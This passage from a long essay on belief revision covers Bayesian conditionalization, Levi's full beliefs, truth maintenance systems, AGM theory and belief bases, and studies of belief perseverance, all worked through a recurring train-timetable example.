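The most likely explanation is now that the employee had an old timetable and the time has changed. If you take K for granted, you rule this out before you see the listing. The listing is evidence against K and T both being true, but because you have fixed K as certain, you can only lower the probability of T.

Even so, T drops much less when K is fixed, because K still supports it at full strength. Suppose you find a second, independent and equally reliable listing that also shows no 11:45 train. With K fixed, T falls to about 0.23 and K stays at 1. You now think the employee probably misread a current timetable, a mistake you originally gave a 1 in 100 chance. With K open, T falls to about 0.03 and K to about 0.14. Treating a false background fact as certain can therefore keep you confident for a while in the beliefs that depend on it, and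 then lead you to a far-fetched explanation of why they were wrong.

### Evidence you aren't sure of

Conditionalization makes your own observations permanent too. If you later realize that you were looking at the Saturday page, you can't lower your credence that the Sunday listing showed no 11:45 train. Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher of probability, proposed a rule for evidence that falls short of certainty. If an experience changes your credence in E to q, then:

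P_new(T) = q × P(T | E) + (1 − q) × P(T | not-E)

Suppose you glimpse the listing on a stranger's phone and are 80 percent sure that it shows no 11:45 train. With K at 0.9 beforehand, P(T | E) is about 0.39 and P(T | not-E) is about 0.99. Your new credence in T is 0.8 × 0.39 + 0.2 × 0.99, or about 0.51. If you then look properly and see that the listing does show the train, q, your credence in E, falls to 0 and your credence in T rises to 0.99.

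Jeffrey's rule lets you learn from uncertain evidence, such as a glimpse, without becoming certain of anything new, but it can't lower a probability that is already 1. The rule sets the new probability of K to a weighted average of its probability given E and its probability given not-E. If K starts with probability 1, both of these are 1, so their average is also 1.

You could try never to give probability 1 to anything that might be false. Every claim would then stay open to revision. But you would need a credence about the timetable, the listing, the station clock and everything else that is relevant to getting home, and you would have to consider all of them whenever you learned something.

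### Certain for now

Isaac Levi kept certainties in the model but denied that they had to be permanent. *Are Full Beliefs an Abstraction from Credal States?* (Levi 1999) divides a person's state of opinion into two parts. The first is her full beliefs, which determine what is a serious possibility for her. The second, which Levi calls her confirmational commitment, is a function that assigns a set of credences to each stock of full beliefs she might have.

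If you fully believe K, it isn't a serious possibility for you that the employee had an old timetable. You may still later have a reason to give K up, a step called contraction. You then treat K as an open question again, rather than as false, and your confirmational commitment determines how confident you should be in it.

One such function can give both calculations about the listing, one with K among your full beliefs and one without it. If you give up K after seeing the first listing, your credence in T drops from 0.85 to 0.39, even though you have learned nothing new about the train. Conditionalization has no step for giving up a full belief. Levi can also describe Jeffrey's rule as a change in the confirmational commitment that leaves full beliefs unchanged, although he doesn't recommend it.

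Full belief in his sense requires probability 1, but probability 1 is not enough. Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The probability that the game will end is 1, so you can be "almost certain" that it will. But you don't fully believe it, because an endless game is still a serious possibility for you.

Olsson, in *The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi*, reports that Levi started out as a fallibilist and had concluded by 1971 that two questions needed separating. The first is whether a claim could be false as far as you are now concerned. Hansson (2010), in *Infallibility and Incorrigibility*, explains that being infallible about a claim in this sense means giving it maximum certainty, so that nothing inconsistent with it counts as a serious possibility. The second question is whether you might later have good reason to drop the claim. Being certain today doesn't settle this,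 so you can be certain of a claim and still be ready to change your mind about it.

Olsson explains that if inquirers aimed at the complete truth in the long run, they could never justify dropping a claim they were still certain was true, because they would risk losing a truth for good. Levi therefore asks them to avoid error only at the next step. Giving up K adds no false belief, so you lose only information. (When several beliefs could go, he wants people to lose as little valuable information as possible, which is one way to rank beliefs by entrenchment.) You may accept this loss because you expect to reach a more informative view later. Or you may want to investigate together with a companion who is certain that the employee had last year's timetable, so you both retreat to what you agree on and start from there.

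Neither reason is entirely convincing. You could set K aside for a joint investigation and still believe it, as the lawyer keeps her private doubts out of her work. And while you are certain of K, you are also certain that any explanation involving an old timetable is false, even if it is a better explanation. So Levi has to say that people can value an explanation for how much it would tell them before they judge whether it is true. This seems right for scientists choosing what to investigate, but less natural for someone who only wants to catch a train.

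### Evidence as knowledge

In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Timothy Williamson gives another account of how something can stop being given. He holds that your evidence is what you know, and that the probability of a claim is its probability given everything you know at the time, calculated from a fixed initial distribution. While you know K, it has probability 1. If you forget K, or a plausible rumor about old timetables makes you doubt it so much that you no longer know it, K drops out of your evidence and you work out the probability of T without it. Conditionalization, by contrast, only adds to what is given.

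Nobody can know a falsehood, so K can be part of your evidence only if it is true. If the employee had an old timetable, you never had K as evidence, however firmly you relied on it. Your confidence of 0.99 in the train was therefore too high from the start. Williamson's theory concerns what your evidence supports, which you may be wrong about. Levi's full beliefs are closer to background facts, because a full belief can be false and still determine which possibilities you consider.

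John Hawthorne and Jason Stanley extended Williamson's approach to action. They argue that you should treat something as a reason for acting only if you know it. In one of their examples, a driver reaches a fork and thinks the restaurant she is looking for is somewhat more likely to be on the left. She can rationally turn left, although she doesn't know it is there. They suggest that she acts on other things she knows: that the left fork goes downhill, that the restaurant is by a river, and that she seems to remember a neighbor saying it was on the left.

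MacFarlane (2023), in *Belief: What Is It Good For?*, replies that these facts aren't enough to make the turn rational. She could know all of them and still have no good reason to go left if she also knew that the neighbor wanted to mislead her. She would need to add that none of her other evidence counts against going left, which is a fact about her whole state of opinion. He concludes that a theory of rational action needs credences.

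### Treating a claim as true

If credences are needed anyway, it is less clear what beliefs are for. Jeffrey raised this challenge in 1970. He suspected that Frank Ramsey, a founder of the theory of credence, had already extracted what was useful from the ordinary notion of belief, but hoped someone would show otherwise.

Ross and Schroeder (2011), in *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment*, argue that a mind with limited time can't reason from credences alone and has to treat some uncertain claims as true. They define treating a claim as true in a decision as evaluating your options by the same procedure you would use if you supposed it was true.

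In their example, Renzo has twenty minutes to return a DVD. The express train costs $3 and will get him there in time. The Broadway train costs $2, but there is an even chance that it won't stop at his station, in which case he will owe a $5 fine. He compares a cost of $3 with an average cost of $4.50 and takes the express. He ignores the chance that the fare has gone up, that the train is very late or that somebody will mug him on the way. If he considered every such possibility, he wouldn't reach a decision before the store closed.

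Renzo can't always work out beforehand what he may safely ignore, either. That would take more reasoning, in which he would again have to ignore some possibilities or consider them all. Ross and Schroeder conclude that people must have automatic dispositions to treat certain claims as true, and that these must be overridden when a mistake would have serious consequences. For example, Sarah is told that the sandwich on the right is almond butter and hands it to a friend without a second thought. If her guest is instead a nephew with a severe peanut allergy, she remembers that a peanut butter sandwich in the fridge looks just like it, and gives him tuna. On their account, believing something consists at least partly in having such a default disposition.

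A default is a better model of a background fact than a permanent probability of 1. You can plan your evening around 11:45 without questioning it, and still hesitate if somebody asks you to bet your house on it.

### Could high credence do the same work?

Several philosophers think belief is just high credence. Ross and Schroeder attribute one version of this view to Brian Weatherson, Dorit Ganson, and Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath. On this version, you believe a claim if you are confident enough in it that you could rationally act as if it were true, at least in the choices that matter. You need more confidence when more is at stake, which would explain why Sarah seems to know what is in the sandwich in one case but not in the other.

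Their first reply is that acting as if a claim is true differs from treating it as true in reasoning. Suppose Renzo includes in his reasoning a 1 in 10,000 chance that the scanner will reject his ticket and he will have to buy another. The average costs are then $4.5002 for the Broadway train and $3.0003 for the express, so he still takes the express. He is confident enough in his ticket to act as if it will work, but he has saved himself no effort in reasoning.

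They also imagine Quirin, who treats a claim as true when his credence in it is between 0.99 and 0.999999. When his credence is higher than that but below 1, he treats the claim as merely very probable. If belief were credence above some threshold, Quirin could stop relying on a claim by coming to believe it more firmly. This example persuades only people who already think that belief involves a disposition to reason in a certain way, and Wimmer (2021) denies that it does. But the example does show that high credence alone can't explain how people simplify their reasoning, whatever we call belief.

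Another reply is that if you believe the train leaves at 11:45 and it doesn't, you were wrong, whereas if you only gave 11:45 a credence of 0.99, you can say that you took no stand and allowed that it might be false.

The remaining replies apply only to versions on which belief depends on what is at stake. Stella is extremely confident that steel is stronger than Styrofoam, but she wouldn't bet her life on it to win a penny, and being offered that bet doesn't stop her believing it. Other claims make no difference to anything we do, such as that Salvador Dalí's mustache was once twice as wide as Cleopatra's nose was long. You could rationally act as if this were true however unlikely you thought it was, so a simple version of the view implies that you believe it. Weatherson avoids this by also requiring a credence above 0.5. But then somebody who gives a coin a 0.5005 chance of landing heads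 might count as believing that it will land heads, if nothing she cares about depends on it.

### The cost of simplifying

Treating a claim as true can make reasoning easier. Staffel, in *How Do Beliefs Simplify Reasoning?* (2019), considers someone who wants to know how likely it is to rain at a tennis match but can't remember where the match is. Their credence is 0.48 for New York, 0.48 for Boston and 0.04 for Los Angeles, and they think the chance of rain in those cities is 0.7, 0.9 and 0.1. If they include all three cities, they get a 0.772 chance of rain at the match. If they take it for granted that the match is in New York or Boston and treat the two as equally likely, they can just average 0.7 and 0.9 to get 0.8, which is close enough for deciding about an umbrella.

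To take this shortcut, she has to raise her credences in New York and Boston from 0.48 to 0.5 each. Some philosophers propose that people adjust all their credences in this way, as if they had learned the claim they are taking for granted. Staffel calls this pseudo-conditionalization, because the calculation is the same as in conditionalization but the person hasn't learned anything. If you stop worrying about the employee's timetable and set K at 1 for the evening, you ought to raise your credence in the train from 0.92 to 0.99.

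This adjustment is easy with two claims but can be very hard with many. Computer scientists have shown that probabilistic inference in general is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that stays fast for every problem as the number of claims grows. Psychologists have also found that people only approximate conditionalization, for example by changing their estimates too little in response to evidence. If the purpose of belief is to simplify reasoning, it would be odd for people to have to do such a demanding calculation every time they relied on a belief.

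Staffel therefore denies both that people pseudo-conditionalize and that they ideally should. She compares requiring it to providing bikes so that students can get around campus faster, and then forbidding them to ride above walking speed. If people use simpler methods, their opinions will sometimes fail to fit together. For example, you might start taking K for granted but leave your credence in the train at 0.92 because you did not recalculate it.

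She also discusses Jonathan Weisberg's proposal that people store information in memory rather than ready-made beliefs or credences. When you try to recall the capital of Iceland, your confidence in "Reykjavik" depends partly on how easily the name comes to mind. On this view, you can recall the same stored item as a plain fact on one occasion and as a probable claim on another. That would help explain how the train time can change roles without changing its content.

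Kinney (2025), in *How (Relational) Beliefs Simplify Reasoning*, defends a version of pseudo-conditionalization that a limited mind could carry out. It relies on outright beliefs about which claims influence which others. The train example includes roughly this kind of assumption, that what the employee was reading doesn't affect how reliable the listing is. This lets you skip several calculations, but it would be false if the website copied its times from the timetable on his desk.

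*Reasoning simplifying attitudes* argues that acceptance and imagination, like belief, can simplify reasoning, but that credences can't. If so, simplification helps explain why people need some attitude besides credence, but not why that attitude should be belief. Staffel, like Cohen, treats acceptance as voluntary, and she adds that people usually select automatically what to take for granted when they set up a problem.

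### Reasons for other people

MacFarlane doubts that belief simplifies decisions. Suppose Sam is 99 percent sure that he can walk across a narrow board without falling. He will use it to cross a shallow ditch to get his lunch, but not to cross a deep chasm. If his belief in the first case is a default that he drops when the stakes rise, something must alert him to drop it. MacFarlane thinks that Sam would have to keep track of his credences and of how bad each outcome would be, which the belief was supposed to spare him from doing. He compares this to a parent who lets a teenager drive but has to stay ready to take over.

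A defender can answer that the alarm may be much cruder than a full calculation. Sam could react to the sight of a long drop, as a smoke detector reacts to smoke without estimating the chance of a fire. He would have some false alarms and miss some dangers, as we should expect from a shortcut.

MacFarlane also uses the point about being wrong against Ross and Schroeder. To simplify a bet, you might assume that a coin will land heads or tails. If it lands on its edge, you weren't necessarily mistaken, because you may have been ignoring that outcome for convenience. This is true if you set the possibility aside deliberately, but it is less clear if you took heads or tails for granted without thinking about it and would probably be astonished to see the coin on its edge.

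In MacFarlane's account, belief keeps track of what a person would accept as a reason, and people need reasons mainly to coordinate with others. You and a companion can't compare all your credences, but you can agree that the train leaves at 11:45 and that this is a reason to skip dessert. He compares this to digitizing a picture, which loses detail but makes the picture easy to copy exactly.

The account explains why belief is all-or-nothing. If you stop believing that the train leaves at 11:45 but still think it very likely, the departure time stops being one of your reasons to leave the table, rather than becoming a slightly weaker one. You may now cite the fact that it is likely instead. Resentment likewise depends on belief. In an example from the philosopher Lara Buchak, somebody has stolen your phone, and the only suspects are a man and two women. Even if statistics show that men commit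 98 percent of phone thefts, it would be wrong to resent the man on that basis. According to MacFarlane, this is because resentment requires a reason, and you don't yet believe the man did anything to resent.

MacFarlane accepts that a dog can have credences but no beliefs, because it never gives reasons or asks for them. Sperber instead starts from a mouse, which acts on stored data and has no one to justify them to. A person planning a Sunday alone also uses the train time, 11:45, without having a listener in mind. MacFarlane says that even when we reason alone, we look ahead to what we could tell somebody who challenged us. That describes how you would defend the train time better than how you use it to decide when to leave.

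## Models that store sentences with their reasons

Probabilities represent how confident a person is, but not her reasons. In the 1970s, computer scientists needed programs that could change one item in a large store of conclusions and then work out what else had to change. Jon Doyle, who built one, describes the method as keeping track of which information the program computed from which. Philosophers and logicians later developed theories of what the result of such a change ought to be. Both groups represent beliefs as sentences that an agent either holds or doesn't, so you can trace exactly what happens to your belief about the train time when you stop trusting the employee.

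### In and out

Doyle's truth maintenance system of 1979 works alongside another program, the problem solver, which draws conclusions and reports each inference it makes. The truth maintenance system stores each inference as a justification. Johan de Kleer's *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986) summarizes the design. Each sentence has a node, which is "in" if the sentence currently counts as believed and "out" if it doesn't. A node is in when it has at least one valid justification. The simplest justification is two lists of nodes, and it is valid when everything on the first list is in and everything on the second is out.

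If "the train leaves at 11:45" is "out", the system has no current reason to count it as believed, but the sentence isn't necessarily false. Its negation is a separate sentence that needs its own justification.

A premise has a justification with nothing on either list, so it stays in no matter what else changes. An assumption has a justification with at least one sentence on the second list, so it is in only while every sentence on that list is out. For example, "he is reliable" could be in unless "he used an old timetable" is in. The system also rules out circular support, so two sentences can't keep each other in.

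The problem solver can mark a node as a contradiction. If the system comes to believe that node, it follows the justifications back to the underlying assumptions and withdraws one of them. A simpler program would undo its most recent choice, even if that choice had nothing to do with the contradiction. De Kleer compares methods on a small puzzle with three two-way choices. Trying every combination takes 24 slow calculations, and undoing the latest choice each time takes 14, of which he counts eight as easily avoidable. The practical purpose of storing reasons was to avoid such unnecessary calculations.

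### Withdrawing the employee's reliability

Suppose the system stores four sentences from the train case:

- "He said 11:45" is a premise.
- "He is reliable" is an assumption, in unless "he used an old timetable" is in.
- "The train leaves at 11:45" is in if the first two sentences are in.
- "We can dine until 11" is in if the train time is in.

You then learn that he used an old timetable, and the change spreads as follows:

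1. "He used an old timetable" comes in.
2. The justification for "he is reliable" stops being valid, so that sentence goes out.
3. The train time has no other justification, so it goes out too.
4. "We can dine until 11" depended on the train time, so it goes out as well.

"He said 11:45" stays in, because he did say it.

Now suppose the system stores the train time as a premise of its own. The first two steps are the same, but the change stops there, even if the system still has the old justification that mentions the employee, since one valid justification is enough.

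| Sentence | Before the news | After it, with justification records | After it, with the time as a premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| He said 11:45 | In | In | In |
| He is reliable | In | Out | Out |
| The train leaves at 11:45 | In | Out | In |
| We can dine until 11 | In | Out | In |

Sperber's account left open whether a plain copy of a claim keeps a working link to its source. In Doyle's system it can. The problem solver uses the train time in any inference it fits, without considering the employee, and the link to him matters only when something changes. So a claim can be a background fact and still be open to revision when news arrives about its source, as long as the system has a record of where the claim came from.

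A premise in Doyle's sense is also harder to withdraw than most background facts. Suppose a timetable posted at the station shows no 11:45 train, and the system assumes that this timetable is current. If the system has recorded its justification for the train time, the contradiction rests on two assumptions, that the employee is reliable and that the timetable is current, and the system can withdraw either. If the train time is a premise, the system can withdraw only the assumption about the timetable. It then concludes that the timetable is out of date, much as fixing the employee's reliability at probability 1 led to a far-fetched explanation.

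Most people would believe the timetable on the wall. A better model therefore treats your remembered 11:45 as an assumption that stays in unless "a current timetable shows another time" comes in, and it doesn't mention the employee. News about him then has no effect on the assumption, but you drop it as soon as you see a current timetable with another time.

### Labels that list assumptions

Doyle's system works with one consistent set of beliefs at a time. De Kleer needed to compare several because he was writing programs to find faults in electronic circuits. One such program assumes that each component works and predicts what a measurement should show. When two predictions conflict, at least one of the assumptions behind them must be false, which narrows down where the fault is.

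His assumption-based system labels each sentence with the sets of assumptions from which it follows. The label leaves out any set that contains a smaller set from which the sentence also follows. When a set of assumptions leads to a contradiction, the system records the set as a "nogood" and removes it, along with every set that contains it, from all labels.

Suppose an online listing also shows an 11:45 train. Let R be the assumption that the employee is reliable, and L the assumption that the listing is accurate. The label of the train time is {{R}, {L}}, because either assumption is enough to support it. To find out whether you could still rely on 11:45 if the employee were unreliable, the program only checks whether the label contains a set without R, and doesn't need to withdraw anything.

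If you store the train time as a premise, the system adds the empty set to the time's label, because the time now holds without any assumptions. The empty set is a subset of both {R} and {L}, so the system deletes those two and the label becomes {{ }}. The sentence then holds in every consistent context, and no further problem solving can remove it. The old justification from the employee's word is still in storage, but nothing in the label refers to him. Similarly, a person may be able to recall who told her something but never have occasion to.

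Labels can also keep suppositions apart from facts. If the program assumes that the Earth is flat and infers that it isn't spherical, the conclusion's label includes the assumption. Like Sperber's last step, in which Mary puts her conclusion back inside "Peter believes that...", this keeps the conclusion from being treated as a fact. But the label doesn't record that the supposition is Peter's belief.

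In de Kleer's system, how easily the problem solver can take back a claim depends largely on how it stored the claim, before it knew the claim would turn out to be wrong. To make a justification retractable, the problem solver has to attach an extra assumption to it, which it can later contradict. De Kleer calls it a bad idea to remove a justification directly, because the system must then recompute the label of everything that depended on it. If the justification had helped to produce a nogood, the change could affect every label in the system.

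### What should be left after a change?

In 1985, Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the leading theory of belief revision, now called AGM after their initials. It describes what a rational change of belief should result in, but not how a program should compute it. The theory represents an agent's beliefs as a set K that contains everything that follows from it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Logic of Belief Revision*, 2006). Nobody believes all the consequences of their beliefs, so Levi suggested reading K as what a person is committed to believing.

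If Cn stands for "all the logical consequences of", the three operations are:

- Expansion adds a sentence p and removes nothing: K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}).
- Contraction, K ÷ p, removes enough of K that the rest no longer implies p.
- Revision, K * p, adds p and removes whatever is needed to keep the result consistent.

The Levi identity defines revision in terms of the other two operations:

K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

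To accept that there is no 11:45 train, you first give up the claim that there is one and then add the new claim. Deleting the old claim isn't enough, because you also believe that the employee said 11:45, that he is reliable, and that if both are true, the train leaves then. The old claim follows from these three beliefs, so you have to give up at least one of them, and logic doesn't determine which.

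AGM's main method starts with the largest subsets of K that don't imply the unwanted sentence. A selection function picks the best of these subsets, and the agent keeps the sentences they share. Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by entrenchment instead, which is equivalent in well-behaved cases. More entrenched beliefs are more useful for explanation or inquiry, so a person should generally give up a single observation before a law of nature.

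Two of his rules are enough for the train case. If one sentence implies another, the first is at most as entrenched as the second, because you can't give up the second without giving up the first. A conjunction is only as entrenched as its least entrenched part. When you contract by the train time, you keep every belief that is more entrenched than the time. So if what the person who told you the time said, and the step from his word to the time, are both more entrenched than the time, you keep both and give up the belief that he is reliable.

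In basic AGM theory, an agent can give up any belief except a logical truth. The result of a contraction must contain all its own consequences, and a logical truth such as "either it is raining or it isn't" follows from any set of sentences, even the empty set, so contraction can't remove it. Any other belief can be removed because the agent could always retreat to the logical truths alone, which don't imply that belief. The agent can give up even "The Earth existed 200 years ago", though that belief could be near the top of the ranking and among the last to go.

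Entrenchment measures how reluctant someone is to give up a belief, not whether she thinks about it. A mathematician considers Fermat's last theorem as a claim, yet she would give it up far less readily than you would give up 11:45.

### Protected beliefs

AGM also requires that revision always succeed, so the agent accepts any new claim, however implausible. Several later models drop this requirement, which allows some beliefs to be permanent.

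In Makinson's screened revision (1997), the agent has a core of protected beliefs. She ignores a new claim that contradicts the core. She accepts any other claim, giving up beliefs outside the core if needed for consistency. In the credibility-limited revision of Hansson and colleagues (2001), the agent instead revises her beliefs only when the new claim belongs to a set of claims she is willing to accept. A belief is safe from revision if every claim that conflicts with it is outside that set.

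In irrevocable revision, also called radical revision, a belief can become permanent when the agent adopts it. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026), a survey of the field, describes this in terms of possible worlds, complete ways things could be. Once the agent accepts a claim, the worlds in which it is false become inaccessible to her. Conditionalization has the same effect when it raises a claim's probability to 1.

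These models can represent something like Wittgenstein's hinges, but in their basic forms they don't let the hinges change over time, as his river comparison does. If "nobody has been to the moon" had been in someone's screened core in 1969, she would have had to ignore the news of the landing. Most people accepted the news, so a model of them also needs a rule for changing the core.

Like entrenchment, protection doesn't depend on whether a person considers the belief as a claim.

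### Beliefs held in their own right

Suppose two travelers both believe that the employee said 11:45, that he is reliable, that the train therefore leaves at 11:45, and that they can dine until 11. The first has only inferred the train time, while the second has also stored it separately. AGM can't distinguish them because K contains every consequence of their beliefs, so it is the same set for both. Almeida and Casals list this among the theory's limitations, since K contains no record of where a belief came from.

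Sven Ove Hansson and others therefore developed versions of the theory that use belief bases. A base is a set of sentences, usually finite, that doesn't have to contain all its consequences. The sentences in the base are the beliefs the agent holds in their own right, and she believes other things only because they follow from the base. The first traveler's base contains:

- He said 11:45.
- He is reliable.
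- If he said 11:45 and he is reliable, the train leaves at 11:45.
- If the train leaves at 11:45, we can dine until 11.

The second traveler's base contains these four sentences and "the train leaves at 11:45". When both travelers give up "he is reliable", the first also loses the train time and the dinner plan, while the second keeps them. Doyle's system gives the same result, but it relies on stored justifications. In standard AGM, an entrenchment ordering could produce either outcome, but somebody would have to choose the ordering with that outcome in mind.

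Bases also avoid trouble with AGM's most disputed rule, Recovery, which requires that if you give up a belief and then add it again, you get back everything you lost. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a reader sees in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend says that the book is a novel, so the reader stops believing that Cleopatra had any children. Later, a reliable source says that Cleopatra did have a child. Recovery implies that the reader must again believe in both the son and the daughter, although the novel was the only source for them.

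The reason is that K is closed under consequence. Because K contained "Cleopatra had a son", it also contained "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son". Contraction keeps this conditional because the conditional doesn't help to prove that she had a child. When the reader then adds that Cleopatra had a child, it follows that she had a son. A base that contains only the two original claims loses both and has no conditional from which to recover them.

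Logicians have tried to drop Recovery without giving up closed belief sets. The most plausible attempt, according to the encyclopedia, is severe withdrawal, but it makes unrelated beliefs interfere with each other. For example, if a scholar believes that her car is in front of the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, there is at least one of these beliefs that she can't give up without losing the other.

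Artificial intelligence researchers similarly distinguish stored beliefs from derived ones. Doyle (1989), in *Constructive Belief and Rational Representation*, calls them manifest and constructive. The agent constructs the derived beliefs when it needs them, like the tacit beliefs that representationalists describe. Doyle argues that constructive beliefs don't have to be exactly what follows logically from the stored ones. For example, an agent whose stored beliefs contradict each other might reason from a consistent selection of them.

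In his model, constructive beliefs change only when the manifest ones do. If you conclude one Sunday that you shouldn't count on the 11:45 train, but your stored "11:45" doesn't change, you might rebuild the old dinner plan from it a month later.

### Should a belief outlast its reasons?

Doyle's system drops a sentence once all its justifications fail. In *Change in View* (1986), the philosopher Gilbert Harman asked whether people should do the same and contrasted two theories of when to keep a belief. On the foundations theory, you should keep a belief only while you have an adequate reason for it, so you need to keep track of your reasons. On the coherence theory, you may keep a belief until you have a particular reason to give it up, for instance because it conflicts with your other beliefs or you realize that your reasons for it were bad.

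Harman defended the coherence theory with an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. People rarely keep track of their original reasons for what they believe.
2. If the foundations theory were right, they should therefore give up most of their beliefs.
3. It would be absurd for them to do that.
4. So having lost track of your reasons for a belief isn't enough to oblige you to give it up.

He also thought it sensible to forget reasons, because remembering all of them would clutter the mind.

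The two theories agree about the day you ask the employee, when you know that his word is your only reason for believing 11:45. They seem to disagree about what you should do months later. On the foundations theory, you should give up the belief as soon as you no longer have a reason for it, even before you hear anything about the timetable. On the coherence theory, you may keep it even after you hear the news about the timetable, because you don't know that the news concerns your belief.

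A defender of the foundations theory can reply that you still have a reason: you seem to remember the time, and your memory is usually right. This reply lets you keep most of your beliefs, but it also removes most of the disagreement between the two theories. If memory counts as a reason, then on either theory you may keep a belief after its original support is gone. Both theories also imply that you should be less sure of 11:45 if you learn that half the train times you remember from last year have changed.

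Harman's argument convincingly shows that the forgetful traveler isn't unreasonable to go to the station for a train that no longer runs, but it doesn't show that forgetting reasons is harmless. If Doyle's system lost the justification for the train time, it would have to drop the sentence or give it a new status that doesn't depend on the employee. If it made the time a premise, a claim whose support nobody could check any longer would become as secure as "he said 11:45", which you heard yourself. A person can limit this risk by remembering sources where a mistake would be serious, such as who told them that a sandwich has no peanuts in it.

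### Justifications and validating contexts

A stored justification resembles Sperber's validating context because both connect a claim with what supports it. But a validating context surrounds the claim and keeps it separate from plain facts. A justification is attached from outside, and the problem solver can use the sentence like any other as long as the justification is valid. A sentence stored in Doyle's system is therefore closer to a plain fact with a traceable reason than to a reflective belief.

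The truth maintenance system also treats each sentence as a single symbol with no internal structure. It therefore has no connection between "He said that the train leaves at 11:45" and "the train leaves at 11:45" until the problem solver supplies a step from one to the other. The basic AGM theory has the same limitation. Some logics can represent one claim inside another with an operator for "believes that", but neither of these models uses one.

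This omission matters most for half-understood claims. Lisa accepts that there are millions of suns because her teacher said so. We could give that sentence a node and justify it by the teacher's word and his reliability. If she stopped trusting him, the node would correctly go out. But while it was in, the model would use the claim as an ordinary premise, without recording that Lisa doesn't yet know what a sun is.

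The models also don't represent whether an agent is thinking about the reasons. De Kleer's problem solver can check a sentence's label to see which assumptions the sentence rests on, and an agent that did this when asked "How do you know?" would be starting to reason about the claim. But the system updates the labels whether or not the problem solver checks them, so a sentence can gain or lose support without becoming a belief the agent reasons about.

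### The cost of revision

Checking whether beliefs are consistent can take a long time. To check whether some sentences imply another, a program may have to consider every combination of true and false for their simplest parts. With 30 such parts, there are more than a billion combinations. Almeida and Casals report that AGM revision is co-NP-complete in general, so, as with probabilistic inference, no known method is fast in every case.

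De Kleer's system has a similar problem in principle, since n assumptions can form 2ⁿ sets. He still considered it practical with 1,000 assumptions, because contradictions usually appear in small sets. Once the program finds a contradictory set, it can ignore every larger set that contains it.

Storing reasons was a central concern before AGM. In 1980 Doyle and London compiled a bibliography of about 250 works on belief revision, and Almeida and Casals count 67 of them under recorded logical dependencies. AGM replaced such mechanisms with general rules that don't specify how a program stores its beliefs. This made methods easier to compare but removed the record of where a belief came from. Work on belief bases during the 1990s restored part of that record.

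In August 2026, Almeida and Casals still described a wide gap between theory and working systems. Programs can approximate AGM revision, but researchers have a poor understanding of how much of its rationality these approximations preserve. The theory gives little guidance on where an entrenchment ordering should come from. The original rules also don't specify how one revision should depend on earlier ones, and the many later proposals differ in how much of an agent's history they keep.

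Almeida and Casals argue that the theory of belief bases is now mature enough to build into real agents, and that programs from the 1970s and 1980s contain useful ideas for doing so. Their paper is a historical review and leaves the detailed designs to later work. Until someone builds and tests such agents, it will be hard to know whether keeping the reasons for beliefs is worth the effort outside small, carefully described problems.

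## How people revise information they already treat as fact

Doyle's system drops a sentence as soon as its last valid justification fails. To find out whether people do the same, psychologists have given participants a reason to believe something, taken the reason away and measured how much of the belief remained.

### After the debriefing

Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, reported two experiments, one with 60 female high school students and one with 144 female undergraduates. Participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, and an experimenter told them that they had done well or badly. The feedback was unrelated to their answers, and the experimenter then explained this in detail. Participants who had been told they did well still rated themselves as better at the task than those who had been told they did badly.

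In the second experiment, other students watched and overheard the whole session, including the debriefing, and their impressions of the person doing the task also persisted. The observers had no stake in how good she was at it, so vanity can't be the whole explanation.

Ross and colleagues also found that participants generally gave up their false views of themselves when the experimenter described how first impressions can outlast a debriefing. They had been able, in Helton's sense, to revise these views all along, but the ordinary debriefing hadn't led them to do it.

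This design resembles the case of the railway employee, because the debriefing removes a reason for a participant's belief without telling her that she is bad at the task. But you had forgotten who told you 11:45. These participants had heard the feedback minutes earlier, and the experimenter pointed out the connection, so forgetting the source doesn't explain why their beliefs survived.

People who still believe a claim after learning that the evidence for it was false may have found other reasons to believe it in the meantime. Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, gave participants two case studies suggesting either that risk-takers make better firefighters or that they make worse ones. Some participants also wrote down why this might be so. The experimenters then revealed that they had invented the cases. Participants still leaned toward the theory their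 cases had suggested, partly because of the explanations they had thought of.

Perhaps you reason that a firefighter who takes risks will go into a burning building sooner. That reason doesn't depend on the case studies, so the debriefing doesn't weaken it. In a truth maintenance system, the theory would now have a second justification and correctly stay in. A belief can therefore outlast its original evidence even in a mind that keeps perfect track of its reasons. The mistake is ignoring that you would have found an equally good reason for the opposite theory (reckless firefighters get hurt) if the cases had pointed the other way.

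Other experiments show how easily people come up with reasons. In studies that Bendaña and Mandelbaum describe, participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter showed them the other face as the one they had picked. Most didn't notice the switch and explained why they had chosen the face they had actually rejected. In a similar study in Sweden, researchers reversed moral statements that people had just agreed with, for instance by changing "permissible" to "forbidden", and some people defended the reversed version. Bendaña and Mandelbaum conclude that these people held both opinions. It is at least as likely that they trusted the record in front of them and worked out a justification on the spot. In either case, asking people why they believe something is a poor way to find out what the belief was originally based on.

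### The warehouse fire

Johnson and Seifert (1994), in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, studied a more direct correction, which denies the claim itself. Their earlier conference paper, *Memory and Discredited Information* (1992), describes the design, adapted from a 1988 study by Wilkes and Leatherbarrow. Sixty-four undergraduates read 13 short messages about the investigation of a warehouse fire, one to a page, without turning back.

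Two of the three groups read in the fifth message that a storage closet had contained cans of oil paint and pressurized gas cylinders. Both later read a correction from the police investigator, who said the closet had been empty. One group read it in the next message and the other near the end. The control group read from the start that the closet was empty. After an unrelated ten-minute task, everyone answered factual questions and then ten questions that required inferences, such as what could have caused the explosions.

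| Average per participant | Delayed correction | Immediate correction | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferences that fit careless storage | 3.5 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| References to the paint or cylinders | 2.7 | 3.5 | 1.0 |

All participants in the delayed group and 91 percent of those in the immediate group recalled the correction. Excluding those who didn't recall it did not change the pattern.

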